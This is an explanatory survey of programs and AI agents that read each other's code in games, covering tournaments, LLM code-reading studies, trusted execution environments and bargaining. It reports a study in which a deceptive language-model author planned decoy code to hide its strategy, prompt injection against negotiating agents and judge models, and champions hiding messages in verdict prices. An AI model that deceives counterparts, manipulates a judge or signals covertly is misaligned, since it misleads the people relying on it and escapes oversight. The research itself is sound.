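| Copies the opponent's simulated move, with an extra test | 34 | 36.15 (2nd) |
| Waits nine seconds, then usually defects | 33 | 37.08 (1st) |
| Always cooperates (three programs) | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |

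The reruns did not favour conditional cooperation either, since the two best programs defected against almost everyone. The second-best was meant to cooperate but never did so in the tournament. It ran the opponent and copied its move, much like the simulator Oesterheld proposed six years later, but it also used a test to screen out programs that didn't seriously simulate their opponents.

Defecting worked well because hardly anyone punished it. Another participant found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with this one would also have cooperated with a program that always defected.

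The mix of entrants probably explains more of the result than anything else. Many submitted very simple programs because they lacked time or experience. One entrant submitted a program despite noticing that it cooperated with a program that always defects and defected against itself. The few who wrote elaborate programs had prepared mainly for other elaborate programs, but met few of them.

The time limit made things worse for programs that simulated their opponents, because they had to finish within ten seconds even if the opponent was running a simulation of its own. Some entrants added timers that abandoned a slow simulation. The program that did best in the reruns exploited programs without such timers by sleeping for nine seconds before defecting.

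### Prizes that depend on rank

Sleeping could not raise that program's own score, because it got 1 point for defecting against another defector whether or not the opponent ran out of time. But an opponent that ran out of time got 0 instead of 1, and the author later said this was the purpose. Lowering a rival's score without gaining points makes sense only if the prize depends on rank.

Oesterheld discusses the problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. If a contest rewards rank, an entrant may even give up a few points to make a competitor lose many. The incentive is strongest with two entrants, because one can rise only if the other falls. It weakens as the field grows, because any given opponent is less likely to be a close rival. Ranking also encourages gambling, since someone who cares only about coming first may prefer a 10%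 chance of 100 points to a certain 90. One participant in the 2013 tournament suspected that people had submitted random programs for this reason, since the rules guaranteed only a single run.

Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt others without losing much yourself. The nine-second sleep was one such way, as it involved no loss to the program that used it. A 2014 sequel produced a case where the spiteful program did lose points. The organiser, tetronian2, let programs run each other but not read each other's source code, and each pair played 100 rounds instead of one. The lowest scorers dropped out after each stage. According to one leading program's author, a rival defected near the end of their match, which left the rival 2 points worse off and the author's program 5 points worse off. The author thought this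 would be a stupid move in an ordinary repeated game but a good one in a knockout.

Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive, but it would also pay people just for entering. Oesterheld instead suggests splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Each program plays only programs from the other group, and the organisers rank it only against its own group, so nobody gains from an opponent's loss. However, each program then meets about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable.

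Contests that reward rank may show less cooperation than an arena would, because principals in an arena have no prize for rank to win. However, the 2013 tournament lacked programs that reciprocated cooperation, and a better prize would not have changed that.

### Better readers and a forged match

The 2014 entrants were better prepared. The organiser ran a knockout between eleven programs 1,000 times. In 963 of these runs, the same three programs reached the final and tied by cooperating with each other throughout. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish defection, and cooperated if it would. The 100-round matches also made cooperation possible, because a program could remember a defection and punish it in later rounds.

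*The Darwin Game* (2020), another forum contest, showed what can go wrong when programs recognise each other by their text. In each turn of a match, two programs each named a number from 0 to 5. Each scored its own number if the total was at most 5; otherwise both scored nothing. High-scoring programs got more copies in the next round. A group of players agreed to submit programs that shared most of their code. Each program would check whether its opponent contained the shared code and, if so, cooperate with it until a later round, when the members' private strategies would take over.

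One member spent more than eight hours looking for a way to pass the check with a program that behaved differently. The member found an obscure character that the checking code treated as the end of a line but Python did not, and used it in place of the normal line breaks after a comment, a note that Python ignores. The checking code therefore read the shared code as separate lines, while Python treated it as part of one long comment, skipped it, and ran the member's own strategy.

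The forged program cooperated with the group and tried to exploit simpler programs. Its copies displaced every other program in *The Darwin Game*'s final run, though a strong early lead against the simple programs also helped. A player who had refused to join the group had asked beforehand how surprised its members would be if someone got past the check. That player's program contained code that sabotaged any program trying to simulate it. The winner did not know about this code but had simulated only very simple opponents because of a general worry about malware.

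Both tricks depended on how the programs handled each other's text. The group's check compared cleaned-up versions of the two texts, which were not what Python ran. The exact-match champion *M* avoids this problem if it compares the raw texts character by character. Sabotage is harder to rule out. An arena that permits simulation has to run each simulated champion where it cannot affect the one simulating it.

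### Can language models read a champion?

Writing and analysing programs is much less work for a language model than for a hobbyist working to a deadline. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging 76 lines each. Given one program's code, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

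To check that models weren't relying on helpful names, the researchers also removed the comments and the programs' names, and in a third version replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows accuracy for all twelve models. The researchers told the models to think step by step, except for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering by default.

| Model | Original code | Program names and comments removed | Nearly all names scrambled |
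|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.4% | 87.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 83.0% | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
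| Mistral Small 24B | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Thinking step by step helped some models a lot. Without it, Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right, which is worse than guessing. Models also made more mistakes on the 85 programs that used randomness.

An accuracy of 88% would be enough to support cooperation in the one-shot game used here. Suppose Column's champion predicts the move of Row's champion with this accuracy, whether that move is to cooperate or defect, and then makes the same move it predicts. Row gets an average of 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 by cooperating and 1 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.48 by defecting.

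But the test was easier than reading an opponent's champion. Nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader, and scrambling the names leaves the logic intact. The question also doesn't separate conditional from unconditional cooperators, because both cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. A champion like PrudentBot has to tell them apart, because it exploits unconditional cooperators. On the other hand, all twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much better at programming.

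### Do their champions cooperate?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. The model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python. The two programs played ten rounds, each with access to the other's current source code. Each side then saw the results and the opponent's code before writing a new program. A run consisted of ten such cycles, and each pairing had ten runs.

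One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other, the Coin Game, is played on a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

The authors worked under one of three instructions:

- *Selfish* authors were to maximise their own score.
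- *Cooperative* authors were to do the same in the most cooperative way they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves.
- *Deceptive* authors were to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

All three types of author generally scored highest against cooperative authors. Selfish and deceptive authors took only moderate advantage of cooperative ones. Deception brought little benefit, as deceptive authors did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Selfish authors did best in the Coin Game, while in the prisoner's dilemma the ranking depended on which types were paired.

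GPT-4o classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative authors mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive authors tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the others, and only they often used feints, which are pieces of code designed mainly to mislead.

In one Coin Game run, a deceptive author noticed that its opponent always headed for a coin by a fixed rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment calling the method a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program does predict the opponent, but it has no decoy and no comment. The coding instructions had forbidden comments, and anyone who reads the loop can see the prediction. This is a single example, but it shows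 that an author can plan a deception without writing a deceptive program.

Programs analysed their opponents' source code most in the first of the ten meetings, and much less after that. The authors still reacted to each other, and GPT-4o judged fewer than 10% of later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous one. But they read each other's programs between meetings and wrote new ones that responded mainly to the opponent's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. Their cooperation therefore resembles ordinary cooperation in a repeated game more than the one-shot cooperation of *M* or the proof-searching champions.

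Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which type would last by simulating a population in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's. In the Coin Game, selfish authors took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of all cooperative authors and a population of all deceptive authors were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares. The researchers call these stable populations approximate program equilibria because they are stable only against the other two types, whereas a true program equilibrium must be stable against every program.

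A smaller experiment addressed *M*'s sensitivity to trivial differences. Without agreeing on a text beforehand, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. However, the instructions had suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce much the same pattern even if the programs were bad at judging similarity.

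Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later replaced the single attempt with repeated revision in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. A model rewrites one player's program as the best reply it can find to the other's code, using the program's scores and automatic checks, and the process then repeats. This solved several coordination games and a task in which players collect food together on a grid. The results show that models can fit one program to another, but they are weaker evidence about cooperation under temptation, because no player in a coordination game gains by abandoning a good outcome alone.

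### Strategies in plain language

Submitters could also write their strategies in ordinary prose for a language model to apply. Oesterheld has run a small prisoner's dilemma tournament with prompts instead of programs. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, from November 2025, one player, the dictator, divides 60 units between itself and a recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both strategies and works out what split the dictator's strategy implies. Each strategy plays both roles. A strategy's payoff is the logarithm of its share, so getting 30 units twice is worth more than getting 60 once and nothing once.

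The organiser published the results of a small example tournament. One strategy, "tiger", consists of a roar and a statement that it always takes all 60 units. "Friend-to-all" always divides equally, and gave tiger 30 in *Round 14*. "Hard-line" shares only with strategies that make sharing conditional, and gave tiger nothing in *Round 15*. It gave friend-to-all nothing in *Round 6*, because it counts generosity to selfish strategies as an offence. "Conditional-cooperator" treated friend-to-all the same way in *Round 18*.

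The conditional strategies recognised each other even though their texts differ a good deal. Conditional-cooperator divided equally with hard-line in *Round 1*, and hard-line did the same with a third conditional strategy, "anti-exploiter", in *Round 8*. Exact-match champions would have defected in both cases. A language model can judge what a strategy means, so submitters don't have to agree on its wording or prove anything about it. But these few illustrative games don't show what strategies competing entrants would write.

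This flexibility also creates a new weakness. A reader of the announcement expected the contest to become a search for text that makes the model favour whoever wrote it, whatever the other strategy says. The reply was that someone reviews the strategies by hand and rejects clear attempts at this. That may work for a forum game, but the reviewer has to read both sides' strategies, and missing a subtle attempt would let one side control the verdict.

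## Running programs without revealing them

An arena has to show champions each other's full text, because champions that read only part of it may be unable to tell a cooperator from a defector. The principals can be shown much less, because each needs to learn only which action to carry out. This matters when a champion has to bargain, because it may need confidential information, such as the lowest price its principal would accept, how an unpatented invention works, or how strong its principal's army is.

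DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that a party that shares its source code may give away private facts and get nothing in return. One remedy is to keep strategy and private facts in separate modules and show only the strategy. Another is a "secure box". AI systems would put copies of themselves in the box, which could read each other's full code but could not act on the outside world. The copies would report only what each side's program had agreed to reveal, and the box would delete its contents if one tried to send out anything else. Building such a box requires a computer that can hide data from its owner.

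### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter, and that can certify which code it is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a version built into AMD's server processors. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each protected program, and the chip uses that key to encrypt what the program writes to memory. The machine's operator still controls the rest of its software but sees the program's memory only in encrypted form. The hardware also detects attempts to alter that memory or replace it with an older copy.

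The certificate is called an *attestation*. When a program starts, the security processor computes a short fingerprint of its code and signs a report containing the fingerprint. The signing key comes from values fixed in the chip at the factory, so anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

To use a TEE as an arena, the principals agree on the arena's code and calculate its fingerprint. A host loads the code, and each principal checks that the signed report shows the right fingerprint. After this check, each principal sends its champion over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The arena gives each champion the other's text, runs both, sends out the two actions and erases everything else. The principals can rely on the erasure because they have read the code that performs it, and the report shows that this code is running. The host may have copied the encrypted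 memory, but the copy is useless without the key, which never leaves the chip unencrypted.

The host can still stop the run at any time. An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct, so a malicious champion could exploit a bug in the arena that both principals overlooked. The attestation also doesn't show whether the principals will obey the verdict.

### Attacks by the host

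TEEs are least reliable against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. These servers always encrypt the same data in the same memory location the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to work out a secret signing key. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, they could sign false reports for programs that had no protection.

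In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described a cheaper device, built from $159 of parts, that an attacker can install in minutes. It blocks some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The researchers used this on Intel's TEE to give a rogue program the fingerprint of a legitimate one. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their TEEs' protection.

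Other attacks need only control of the machine's software and ordinary hardware. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attacker diverts some of the AMD security processor's start-up traffic to a device they control, such as a graphics card, which leaves important memory protections off. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack gave access to a protected program's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and a separate test produced forged attestations. AMD had firmware to address the flaw in August but did not plan to send server makers the full platform update until December. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret behind all the signing keys on AMD's first generation of these chips. With it, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, even one the machine isn't running.

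Even when an attestation report is genuine, an attacker can silently divert the connection so that the user checks a legitimate machine but sends data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and that none prevented this.

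A principal should therefore not host an arena that will hold its rival's secrets. Chuang and colleagues mention lists of approved processors and checks that a machine is in a secure location. Two companies could use a data centre that neither controls. Rival states might need to guard the machine together. A state that suspects the chip's manufacturer of helping its rival would gain little from a TEE.

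### Secure multiparty computation

Principals who don't want to trust any chip could use secure multiparty computation. They exchange encrypted or scrambled messages until they have jointly calculated a result, and neither learns more about the other's input than it can infer from the result. Each principal's champion would be its secret input. The security comes from mathematics, and with two principals there is no third party to bribe.

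The drawback is speed. Comparing two texts, as *M* does, is a simple calculation, but running a large neural network or a long search for proofs this way takes far more computing than running it openly. TEEs are much faster. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a test in which the protected mode of NVIDIA's graphics chips slowed language models by no more than 7%.

### Selling an invention without showing it

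Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, apply TEEs to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to examine an idea before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after examining it. The title plays on "NDA", a non-disclosure agreement. Suing someone who breaks an ordinary NDA is expensive, and proving that they used the idea is often hard.

In the model, an invention is worth *ω* if the buyer invests in it. Only the seller knows *ω* at first. Without a deal, the seller can make α*ω* from it, where α is between 0 and 1. If the seller reveals the invention without protection, the buyer takes it and pays nothing. The seller therefore reveals nothing and gets α*ω*, while the buyer gets 0.

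With a TEE, they proceed as follows:

1. Each side decides whether to delegate to an AI agent inside the TEE. If either refuses, the seller keeps the invention secret as before.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
3. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together.
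5. If either declines or time runs out, the TEE deletes everything.

The agents divide the gain from the deal equally. The seller gets what it could have made alone plus half of the rest, so the price is

*P* = α*ω* + ½(*ω* − α*ω*) = ((1 + α)/2)*ω*.

Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the buyer's investment and $2 million without it, so α is 0.2. The deal creates a gain of $8 million. The buyer pays $6 million, which leaves each side $4 million better off. The seller has no reason to hide any part of the invention from the agents, because doing so would only lower the price.

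Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome once both sides use a sufficiently secure TEE. But as with the traders' mediator, both sides may also refuse to use one in equilibrium, because delegating alone achieves nothing.

The proof also requires the buyer's agent to judge correctly what the invention is worth and both agents to know α, and a TEE can't ensure either. If the seller in the example persuaded the buyer's agent that it could make $6 million without the buyer, the price would rise from $6 million to $8 million.

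The seller could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. But the buyer learns only the answers to the questions it thought to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who expects a forklift after receiving proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the product is an elephant.

### How valuable a secret can be

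Because any one TEE might fail, Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several, each run by a different provider. Any *k* providers can reconstruct the secret by pooling their shares, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The TEEs would have to run a secure multiparty computation among themselves to let the agents use the secret without reassembling it in one place.

Suppose *k* providers conspire to steal a secret worth *ω* and split it equally. Each provider's breach has an independent probability *p* of detection. If anyone detects any of the breaches, every conspirator pays a penalty *C* and gets nothing. The chance that they all escape detection is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so conspiring is unprofitable if

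(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *ω*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] × *C*.

Rearranging gives the largest value that is safe:

*ω* ≤ *kC*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]/(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

This is also the final formula in *NDAI*, although the line before it uses *p*ᵏ as the chance of detection, which would be right only if catching the conspirators required detecting every breach. If *p* is 0.2 and *k* is 5, the chance of escaping detection is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the limit is about 10.3*C*. The limit falls quickly as detection becomes less likely.

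| Providers needed (*k*) | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005*C* | 0.05*C* | 0.25*C* |
| 3 | 0.05*C* | 0.50*C* | 2.9*C* |
| 5 | 0.13*C* | 1.5*C* | 10.3*C* |

If an invention is worth more than the limit, the seller can safely show the agents only part of it.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that three out of five large cloud companies could protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. They put *p* at only 0.005 and *C* at $7.5 billion, the value of the TEE business that each company would lose. They also assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect, which roughly triples the chance of catching a conspiracy of three. Without that assumption, the limit would be about $340 million. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

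The recent attacks suggest a more serious problem. If all five companies use the same kind of chip, someone who finds a flaw in it may be able to break into several TEEs without any conspiracy. And *C* measures what a cloud company has to lose, but a technician, a spy agency or the other principal may have much less at stake.

### When agents make mistakes

A secure TEE doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to a bad price. Stephenson and colleagues model this by adding a random error to the buyer's offer. The seller's agent rejects anything below the correct price, so if errors are equally likely in either direction, half of all deals fail. These failures are wasteful because the seller in the example would have been better off selling at any price above $2 million than not selling.

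The buyer can limit overpayment by capping its agent's budget. Suppose inventions are worth anything up to $10 million and α is again 0.2. The correct price is at most $6 million, so the buyer gives its agent $6 million. The buyer then breaks even on average when errors can reach $6 million, whereas without the cap it would lose money once they could exceed $4 million.

Under the paper's own formula, the arrangement tolerates errors as large as twice the budget only if the seller alone could make less than about 9% of the invention's value. When errors can be that large, the buyer profits on average only if the seller's share, (1 + α)/2, is below 6/11, so α, the fraction of the value the seller could make alone, must be below 1/11. This result is narrower than the paper's claim that the arrangement is robust even to very large errors.

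Random errors are also easier to handle than errors the other side causes on purpose. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain for users against tactics such as deception and prompt injection, which hides instructions to the agent in the text it reads. It found that reaching an agreement does not show that the agent represented its user faithfully. A TEE can make unfaithful representation harder to discover, because it may delete the conversation in which the agent was manipulated.

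### Promising to forget

Unlike a person, a program can prove that it has forgotten something, if it runs in a TEE that deletes its memory. Schlegel and Sun study what this adds to game theory by imagining a pill, X, that erases chosen memories. A player who takes it can no longer tell apart some situations that it could before. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it happen, so they can rely on the forgetting when they choose their moves.

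In an example from Wei Dai, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. Each day the customer wants one item and values it at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper with a normal memory charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. A customer who values the item at 0.5 therefore turns it down on the first day to avoid paying more on the second. This shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who is certain to forget the customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.50.

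With the forgetful shopkeeper, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the two together do slightly worse. Forgetting is a form of commitment, and like other commitments it can help one side at the other's expense.

It could also help with arms inspections, which states often refuse because inspectors would see too much. Schlegel and Sun imagine two countries that each send a general to examine the other's weapons. The generals negotiate a settlement based on what they saw, then take the pill so that neither can use the information in an attack. Real generals can't do this, but two champions in a TEE could examine both sides' data and leave behind only the settlement.

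### Revealing information on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton show why being able to prove one's strength may not be enough. In their example, adapted from earlier work on war, one country offers to divide a disputed territory, and a second accepts or fights. The first doesn't know whether the second is weak or strong. If it thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent chooses war.

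A strong country could avoid this by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then attack there. Without the inspection, an attack isn't worth the risk of choosing the wrong place. The strong country may therefore refuse to prove its strength and fight a damaging war instead.

Conditional disclosure solves the problem. The second country submits a program that reveals its information only if the first country's program is committed to an agreed division and to not attacking the weak point. Otherwise, the second country's program reveals nothing and acts to limit the first country's payoff.

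The folk theorem for these programs covers all average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold it to without revealing their own private information. The earlier theorem, without disclosure, also required that players have no reason to misreport their private information. That condition isn't needed here because the programs act on information that has already been proved true.

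The simplest version, like *M*, depends on an exact match. DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapted Oesterheld's simulator. With a small probability ε, the adapted program discloses and cooperates whatever the others do. Otherwise, it does so only if the others do so in its simulation. A player can exploit this by submitting a different program, but gains at most *u*[1/(1 − ε)² − 1], where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. This limit is about 0.1 when *u* is 5 and ε is 0.01.

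All this assumes that nobody can disclose false information. A TEE can certify that a particular program read the number 500,000, but not that the country has 500,000 soldiers. Someone still has to check the facts before they enter the arena, or collect them with instruments that both sides trust.

### Whether language models trust the arena

A language model can't examine the machine it runs on, so it can judge whether it is in a TEE only from what it reads. Bottazzi and Park became interested in this question after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy (*Security awareness in LLM agents*, 2026). They had expected that letting models negotiate in a simulated NDAI arrangement would help them form alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

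They then asked ten models to represent an inventor. A buyer's agent requested full technical details, and another model scored the reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything. The researchers told the inventor's model either that it was not in a TEE or that it was. In two further versions, the inventor's model also had to call a tool that checked the attestation, and the check either passed or failed. Each model was tested on ten inventions, five times in each of the four versions, for a total of 2,000 runs.

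| Model | Told it is not in a TEE | Told it is in a TEE | Told so, and the check passes | Told so, but the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

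On average, simply telling the models that they were in a TEE made them reveal more. A failed check made all ten models reveal less than the claim alone did. A successful check made seven reveal more and three reveal less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably notice signs of danger but don't reliably recognise safety.

The scores are an imperfect measure of trust. An agent might hold back details as a bargaining tactic, and the instructions warned that real TEEs are not perfectly secure. GPT-4o revealed nothing in at least half of its replies after a successful check, which might mean it handled the tool badly. The experiment also had no real TEE, so the "gullible" models were wrong to believe the claim.

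In an arena, the principal can make this judgement for its champion by checking the attestation with ordinary software. If the check succeeds, the principal sends the champion with instructions to disclose whatever the deal requires. *Scaling Trust*, a programme run by ARIA, the British agency that funded the experiment, is building a testing ground for agents that negotiate with one another, due to open in early 2027.

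### What a verdict gives away

Even a perfect TEE has to release the verdict, and a verdict can reveal anything that affects it. In the war example, if the division depends on the second country's strength, the first country can infer that strength from the division. But if the weak point's location has no effect on the division, the verdict reveals nothing about the location. In the invention example, a buyer who pays $6 million for something worth $10 million can work out that α is 0.2, and therefore that the seller could have made only $2 million alone.

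A buyer whose offer fails may learn that the seller wants more, although Bottazzi and Park describe an NDAI session without a deal as revealing nothing, because no transcript comes out. If runs are free and unlimited, the buyer can start with a very low offer and raise it by $100,000 each time. A seller's champion that accepts any profitable offer would then get barely more than its minimum. The arena could prevent this by allowing only one run. Schlegel and Sun mention "one-time programs", which can run only once before their secrets disappear.

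A champion could also hide a message in the verdict. In a sale of ordinary goods, for example, the buyer's champion might learn the seller's costs while bargaining and encode them in the last digits of the price. A price of up to $10 million in whole cents can take about a billion values, enough for 30 yes-or-no answers. If the arena rounds prices to the nearest $100,000, the price can hold fewer than seven. The arena should also announce every verdict at a fixed time, because a champion could otherwise send a signal by running longer.

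Some information gets out before the champions run. If an oil company offers to buy a house, the owner may suspect there is oil underneath, and a company's share price often jumps when investors learn a larger firm wants to buy it. Just knowing that something is possible can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues note that during the Second World War, an announcement that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Principals who want to hide their interest in a particular deal could use the arena routinely, submitting champions even when they expect to refuse.

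## Which program to submit, and what happens when demands conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, a principal that faces a cautious opponent does best by submitting a readable champion that cooperates conditionally. But many negotiations have several possible deals, and each principal prefers a different one. A principal may then do better with a readable champion that is more stubborn than the principal itself.

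### Champions tougher than their principals

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

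Suppose Column submits a flexible champion, which works out what Row's champion will do and then makes whichever move is better for Column. If Row's champion swerves, Column's dares, and Row gets 1. If Row's champion always dares, Column's swerves to avoid the crash, and Row gets 5. Row should therefore submit a champion that always dares.

Row could produce such a champion by giving it a false version of Row's payoffs, in which a crash is worth 2 instead of −9. The champion then does better by daring, whatever Column does, even though Row's real payoffs haven't changed. Economists call this strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by visibly losing the power to concede, for example by sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change.

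Delegation can also help both sides. As Deckel notes in a paper on simultaneous offers, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that players can reach cooperation by sending agents to play for them. Their 1991 paper assumes that each side can see the contract the other has given its agent. Michael Katz, also in 1991, considered contracts that the other side cannot see. A hidden instruction is much less effective because it can't influence the opponent. If Column dares because it expects Row to swerve, and Row's agent has secret instructions to dare, those instructions only cause a crash.

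In an arena, the champions read each other's text, so each can see the other's tough instructions. But a tough instruction helps only if the opposing program gives way. Column could instead submit a champion that swerves against a copy of itself and dares against everything else. Row then gets 3 by submitting the same champion and −9 by submitting one that always dares. This protects Column from exploitation by anyone who expects this champion, but if Row wrongly expects a flexible one and submits a champion that always dares, both sides crash.

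### No champion is best against every opponent

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, no program does best against every opponent. A program called TrollBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that would defect against a program that always defects, so no program can get both to cooperate.

Row's champion therefore has to treat the constant defector in one of two ways, and each has a cost.

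| What Row's champion does against a constant defector | Row's payoff there | Row's best payoff against PrudentBot | Row's best payoff against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Provably cooperates | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Row's champion gets 5 from TrollBot only if it cooperates with the constant defector and defects against TrollBot. No single champion can get the best payoff in all three columns, however much computing power it has.

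Someone who wanted the constant defector to prosper might have reason to submit TrollBot, since it rewards programs that cooperate with the defector. A principal's choice of champion therefore depends on which champions it expects to meet. PrudentBot is a sensible choice if most opponents are conditional cooperators and few are like TrollBot.

### When both champions demand 60

Expectations matter even more when principals have to divide something. Suppose Row and Column can share 100, and each submits a champion that demands an amount. If the demands total 100 or less, each principal gets what its champion demanded. Otherwise, each gets its fallback, here 0. A discussion under *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* describes bargaining this way.

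If both champions demand 60, the total is 120 and both principals get nothing. Each would have been better off demanding 40. But neither necessarily made a mistake, given what it believed. Suppose Row thinks Column will demand 40 with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2. Then Row's options are worth:

- 40 on average if Row demands 40, which is always compatible
- 0.8 × 50 = 40 if Row demands 50
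- 0.8 × 60 = 48 if Row demands 60

Row does best by demanding 60. If Column has the same beliefs about Row, it also demands 60. Demanding 60 is better than demanding 40 whenever the other side is more than two-thirds likely to demand only 40.

A principal could guard against conflicting demands by submitting a champion that demands 60 but settles for 40 if the other champion won't move. DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* why a principal might not want its champion to settle. If Column expects Row's champion to back down, Column can gain by submitting one that never does. Row may therefore prefer to keep its demand unconditional and accept the risk of getting nothing.

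Participants in online discussions have suggested backing down only some of the time. If Row thinks an equal split is fair and Column demands 60, Row's champion could accept the remaining 40 with probability 0.8. Column then averages 48, less than the 50 it could have had by asking for half. Row averages 32, better than the 0 it would get by always refusing.

This works if Column knows Row's policy before choosing its demand. If Column expected Row to give in, it will already have demanded 60, and both will get nothing a fifth of the time. The policy also relies on the two sides having similar ideas of fairness. If each sincerely believes it deserves 60 and the other deserves 40, each must refuse the other's demand at least a third of the time to keep it from being profitable.

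### Commitment races

If one principal commits to demanding 60 and the other finds out before choosing, the second does best to take 40. Each would therefore like to commit first. This creates a commitment race, in which both sides bind themselves before they have learned much about each other or thought carefully about what to demand. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each build a successor locked into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same.

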